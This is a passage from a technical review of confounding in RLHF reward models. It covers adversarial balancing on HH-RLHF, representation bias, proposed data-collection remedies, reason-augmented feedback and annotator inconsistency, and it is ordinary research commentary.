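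They also found a way to detect missing information. Their method predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single one, then estimates how much of the variation in scores the text explains. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation for helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for the two combined. A low percentage is a useful warning for a developer who has no record of users' objectives, but it cannot show whether those objectives also influenced the prompts.

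The mismatched labels came from GPT-3.5, whereas the original labels on matched examples came from people, so moving from matched to mismatched examples changes the labeler as well as the combination of prompt and objective. If GPT-3.5 agrees with people as often on the opposite objective as on the original one, even a model that perfectly reproduced human labels would score only about 63% on mismatched examples. Base's 54.9% at ρ = 1.0 looks less poor next to that figure. Some of the improvement at ρ = 0.9 could also come from learning GPT-3.5's labeling patterns, though the same labels helped Base very little.

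It is also debatable whether a developer should want high accuracy on all the mismatched examples. A user who judges answers to a request for burglary tips only by helpfulness has a real preference, but Anthropic collected its harmlessness data so that its models would not satisfy it. Many developers would choose something close to the behavior that Siththaranjan and colleagues had to remove, which was judging provocations by harmlessness and other prompts by helpfulness. The experiment is better read as a stand-in for cases where it is reasonable to serve both groups, such as laypeople and experts asking about the same illness.

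Neither experiment trains a language model on the learned rewards. Reinforcement learning could magnify a small error in the reward model, or the error could matter little because it concerns responses that the language model rarely writes. A three-point difference in accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't show which would happen.

### When balancing removes too much

The Adversarial model belongs to a family of machine-learning methods for estimating treatment effects. These methods learn a balanced representation of patients, in which the treated and untreated groups look alike. But the information that distinguishes the groups may also be needed to predict the outcome. Suppose that doctors give a drug mostly to older patients, who recover less often with or without it. A representation that hides who received the drug has to hide age too. Comparing patients with the same representation then means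 comparing older treated patients with younger untreated ones, which makes the drug look worse than it is, even though the researchers recorded everyone's age.

Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) named and formalized this problem in *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation*. A representation can safely discard noise and anything that affects only who gets the treatment, but if it discards a confounder, the treatment effect is no longer identifiable from it. One safeguard is to make the representation invertible, so that one can reconstruct the original information from it, but the adversarial methods they survey do not enforce this.

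Their experiments show that the damage can be large. In a test built on images of handwritten digits, they compared how often each method recommended the wrong treatment. A network without balancing did so in 11.0% of cases and a strongly balanced one in 31.2%. On a benchmark based on a study of infant health, by contrast, the same kind of balancing reduced errors from 2.9% to 1.8%. (These networks balanced the groups by penalizing a measure of the distance between them, not with an adversarial classifier, but they pursued the same goal.)

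*Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities*, a later paper by Melnychuk, Frauen and colleagues (2025), offers an explanation for the difference. In a learned representation, balancing compresses the parts of the data where one group is rare, while accurate prediction requires spreading out the parts where outcomes vary. The two are compatible only if outcomes vary little where overlap is poor. The researchers could assume this for only one of their datasets, the infant-health benchmark. With extreme balancing, the representation becomes the same for every patient.

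HH-RLHF looks like an unfavorable case. Overlap is poorest for prompts that users with one objective rarely write. For example, users who care about helpfulness rarely write provocations, yet the two objectives are most likely to conflict over replies to provocations. The type of prompt also matters within a single objective. Refusing a request for burglary tips may be less harmful than answering it, while refusing and answering a cooking question may both be harmless. Refusals are probably more common among replies to provocations, so pressure on a network to remove information about the type of prompt could also lead it to remove information about whether a reply is a refusal, which the harmlessness head needs.

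The 3.0-point gain shows that this loss did not outweigh the benefits at ρ = 0.9. Balancing can still help when data is limited by making estimates less variable, even if it adds some bias. *Bayesian Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023), which deals with medical treatments over time, describes balancing as a heuristic for that purpose and leaves it out of its main method because of the risk of bias. For reward models, measuring accuracy on matched and mismatched examples over a range of λ would show the value at which the network starts to discard features people care about.

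Another approach is to choose which information to keep rather than which to remove. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that a text arises from two sets of latent variables, spurious ones such as length and non-spurious ones that reflect what people intend to reward. They prove that the non-spurious variables are identifiable under their assumptions, even without a proxy for the spurious ones, and train the reward model on estimates of them. This approach suits a bias toward long answers better than it suits the HH-RLHF experiment, where the type of prompt is a misleading clue to the user's objective but also a legitimate part of judging the reply.

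## Evidence from data collection and later tests of the remedies

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do not measure how strongly real users' objectives correlate with the prompts they write. How urgently platforms need to change their data collection depends partly on this correlation.

### How much confounding to expect

With two groups of users, the bias for a given prompt and pair of responses is the product of two differences:

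(one group's share of the people who write the prompt − its share of the population) × (the gap between the two groups' preferences).

In the medical example, the bias is (0.9 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.20, the gap between the recorded 75% and the 55% that random assignment would give. The bias is large only if both differences are large. If experts wrote 60% of the jargon-heavy prompts and chose the detailed answer only 10 points more often than laypeople, the bias would be one percentage point.

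The first difference is as large as possible in the original HH-RLHF data, but only because Anthropic collected the helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. This is evidence that a developer can introduce confounding when collecting a dataset, but not that ordinary users introduce it.

The evidence on the second difference is better. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts drawn at random from a set of 60, and chose among four responses to each. For most prompts, two of the responses expressed opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, and a third was balanced. People's choices varied widely in every country. These differences cannot come from what people chose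 to ask, because the researchers assigned the prompts. For the same reason, the survey doesn't show which people would have written which prompts.

Researchers could measure the whole bias directly by showing the same responses to the users who wrote the prompts and to randomly chosen strangers, then comparing how often each group prefers each response. Some of the difference between the groups might reflect the strangers' lack of interest or context.

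### The proposals

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation of prompts and responses across a representative population the gold standard. They also propose changes for platforms where users write their own prompts. A platform could ask users to briefly explain their preferences, which would point to the features that mattered without listing every possible feature in advance. It could also infer what a user wants from demographic data or past conversations. A few earlier papers, including their own *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024), use information about users to personalize a model, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write that none of these papers examines confounding.

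Information about users removes confounding only to the extent that it captures the trait responsible. Suppose the platform in the medical example records whether each user works in health care, as 80% of experts and 20% of laypeople do, and that the job is related to prompts and preferences only through expertise. Analysts could estimate the detailed answer's win rate separately for health-care workers and everyone else, then weight the two rates to match the population. They would get 72%, only slightly closer to the correct 55% than the unadjusted 75%. Confounding remains within each group. For example, experts make up 80% of all health-care workers but 97% of those who write jargon-heavy prompts.

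The other proposals concern which comparisons to collect. A platform could ask for labels where the model is least certain, either about a text's features or about its reward. It could also generate two responses that differ in a single feature, so that the choice between them can be attributed to that feature. Generating such pairs requires language models that can change one property of a text without side effects like the typo corrections in Reber and colleagues' rewrites.

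Comparisons of this kind would help to estimate the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which measures how a feature changes choices when everything else stays the same. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt it from research on causal inference with texts. For a yes-or-no feature k of the response,

AMCE_k = ∫ E[L(Z_k = 1, Z'_k = 0, Z_−k = z, Z'_−k = z)] m(z) dz.

The first response has the feature, the second lacks it, and all their other features, Z_−k and Z'_−k, have the same values z. The expectation is the share of people who would choose the first response. The integral averages this share over the possible values of z, with weights m(z) that the analyst chooses. A result of 50% means that the feature makes no difference on average.

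The weights given to different tasks can determine whether a feature appears to be preferred overall. If people prefer the more concise response 70% of the time for summaries and 40% of the time for creative writing, conciseness has an AMCE of 55% when the two tasks count equally, but 43% when creative writing makes up nine-tenths of the weight. Estimating the AMCE also requires the assumptions behind Proposition 2, including latent sufficiency and latent positivity, and a way to extract the features from a text. If the list of features omits something that affects choices, the estimate can attribute its effect to a correlated feature.

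Pairs of answers that differ in only one feature supply missing combinations of features, but they do not remove confounding. If an expert asks a question and chooses between two answers that differ only in jargon, her choice is evidence about people who ask such questions. Finding out what laypeople would choose requires showing the pair to laypeople. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore want such comparisons balanced across demographic groups. If a group never writes certain prompts, its members would have to be given prompts written by other users.

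### Responses that are too alike

A shortage of informative comparisons is easier to document than confounding. Across all of UltraFeedback, the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following is 0.63. Under the normal approximation used earlier, the two qualities would favor different responses in about 28% of pairs. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models at a correlation of 0.6, accuracy was 67.8% on ordinary pairs and 59.7% on pairs where the qualities favored different responses.

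Zhang and colleagues found a more severe shortage in the values that responses express. They had 21 language models answer their survey prompts and used GPT-4o to classify the values in the answers. GPT-4o was right 80–91% of the time on responses with known values. The models' English answers consistently leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of participants. When a model wrote four independent responses to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average, and at least one expressed "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, in 30%. Someone who wants a religious answer to a prompt about grief can't show that preference by choosing among four secular answers.

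Their remedy was to ask one model for all four responses at once and instruct it to make them represent diverse values. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values. If independently sampled responses all had the same chance of expressing traditional values, 15% coverage from four responses would imply a chance of 4% each, and reaching 60% would take about 23 responses. It would take more if some prompts almost never produced such a response.

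The extra variety also improved learning. Zhang and colleagues tried four ways of adapting a language model to particular values, from prompting to reinforcement learning. All four performed poorly with the responses in PRISM, an earlier preference dataset with responses from 21 models, and substantially better with the deliberately varied responses of a single model. The researchers then used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries.

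Of the later tests, this one is closest to the paper's call for targeted data collection, and it supports the argument about latent positivity. The intervention is less controlled than the one Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe. Four responses with different values may also differ in length, tone and quality, so a reward model could still confuse a value with one of these features. More varied responses also don't change who writes the prompts.

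### Stated reasons

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, tested whether reasons help a reward model learn the right feature. In their simulation, a robot arm faces two cubes and should handle the larger one. During training, the larger cube was always red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, so color perfectly predicted the preferred behavior. The researchers then swapped the colors.

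Their method, ReCouPLe, represents the robot's behavior as a vector φ and the stated reason ("the cube is larger") as a vector ψ from a language model. It splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

Both φ∥ and φ⊥ contribute to the reward. Training makes the contribution of φ∥ predict the preference. The stricter of two versions also penalizes any difference in the contribution of φ⊥ between the two behaviors. The model therefore has to use the stated reason to predict the choice.

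| Accuracy after the colors were swapped | Picking up | Placing |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, no reasons | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Reasons as an additional training target | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82.0% | 94.0% |

The middle row shows that the same reasons gave almost no benefit when the training method used them less well, which matters for the proposal to collect reasons. With ReCouPLe, reasons for a quarter of the comparisons were enough to reach 78.3% accuracy on the picking-up task. The advantage was smaller when the model trained on four tasks, and the strict version did worse than training without reasons on the cube-pulling task (86.0% against 90.7%).

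It is uncertain how much of this applies to text. Every comparison in the cube experiment came with the same reason, so the reason could not help distinguish them. It probably helped by linking the tasks, so that the model had to find a single direction that explained the choices both when the larger cube was red and when it was blue. Size, unlike color, explains both. A text dataset would need similar variety, such as some prompts where the accurate answer is long and others where it is short.

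A program generated both the reasons and the preferences, so the reasons were also guaranteed to be true. People may leave out part of their reason or invent one afterward. Someone who picks an answer because it looks thorough may write that it is accurate, and ReCouPLe would then push the reward model toward the wrong feature. Researchers could test ReCouPLe with real people's reasons using Community Alignment, where 44% of the annotations, or about 100,000, include a written explanation.

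Even truthful reasons do not by themselves remove confounding. An expert might write that she chose an answer for its precise terminology. This shows which feature mattered to her, but a reward model trained on that reason may become more confident that everyone wants precise terminology. Her reason helps with confounding only if it also reveals that she is an expert and the model takes this into account.

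### Learned features

Two other groups have tried to separate genuine from spurious features without collecting new kinds of labels. Ng and colleagues prove two results, the simpler of which requires a recorded proxy for the spurious features, such as response length, that takes at least two values. They define genuine features as those independent of the proxy, and the proxy must affect the spurious features strongly enough to reveal them.

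Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's result without a proxy uses differences between labelers instead. Each labeler's reward must be a linear function of some of the latent features, and the labelers must vary enough in how they weight them. Every labeler must care about every genuine feature, and no spurious feature may influence all of them, so the genuine features are the ones that all labelers share. These assumptions rule out the kind of disagreement that worries Kobalczyk and van der Schaar. If laypeople care about plain language and experts don't, the method would discard plain language as spurious. It would also count length as genuine if every labeler were slightly swayed by it.

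Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a proxy. In one experiment, they added "Yes, you are right" mostly to correct answers during training, then varied how often the phrase accompanied correct answers during testing. Their model's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, divide a reward model's representation into a causal part, which determines the reward, and a non-causal part, which the reward ignores. Like Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, they use an adversary with gradient reversal, but they use it to rid the non-causal part of information that predicts people's choices.

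The accompanying theorem requires data from several environments that differ only in their spurious features, and a learned representation whose distribution is the same in all of them. The training procedure doesn't enforce the second condition because it doesn't use information about environments. The adversary could even push spurious features into the causal part. If length predicts choices in the training data, the adversary drives it out of the non-causal part, but the model must still be able to reconstruct the original representation from the two parts together, so length may end up in the causal part. A penalty on the total information in the causal part discourages this but doesn't target length specifically.

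The method nevertheless worked well in practice. Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in HH-RLHF. On test data where the phrase was uninformative, this manipulation lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and their model's by 1.7 points. A language model trained with their reward model also got 74.0% of answers right on two sets of mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for one trained with an ordinary reward model.

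None of this tests user-specific confounding. The theorem assumes that the same features lead to the same reward in every environment, which is false if the environments are groups of users who want different things. The dialogue experiments use HH-RLHF with its original labels, so all their examples from that dataset are matched. A reward model could score well on them and still fail on mismatched examples, as the adversarial model did at ρ = 1.0.

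### Whether labels record preferences

All these remedies assume that a label reflects something stable about the person who gave it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dispute this. They searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. In 136 of the 683 pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points, and in 44 of those 136, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real preference, and that in 14 the person had formed one on the spot.

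They also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of pairs. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

The reactor ratings cast doubt on latent sufficiency if the latent features describe only what a prompt means, because the two versions then have the same features and should get the same judgment. Adding the wording to the features would solve this, but the data would then have to cover many more combinations. Such results are compatible with the consistency assumption, L = L(X; Y, Y'), because two wordings are two different prompts, x₁ and x₂, and a person may have different potential outcomes for them.

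The 44 repeated exchanges bear on consistency more directly, though they don't necessarily violate it either. The BTL model already treats choices as partly random, so a person can judge the same texts differently on different occasions without contradicting it. Consistency is doubtful if the judgment depends on something the platform did not record, such as what the person had just read. Ratings of single responses can't show whether this happens in pairwise choices, because someone who uses a 100-point scale erratically may still choose reliably between two responses. Repeated comparisons with an option to abstain would be more informative.

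Even if many people have no preference, the identification theorems can still hold. The share of people who would pick each response would then be identifiable, but it would be a poor guide to what anyone values.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that, in PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average, and that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may be an artifact of the scale, since a person who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. The researchers leave open whether removing highly inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

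If inconsistent people also write different prompts, inconsistency is itself a confounder. The proposal to record user information would then not help much, because demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral variables explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency. A platform would have to ask people the same question twice to detect it.
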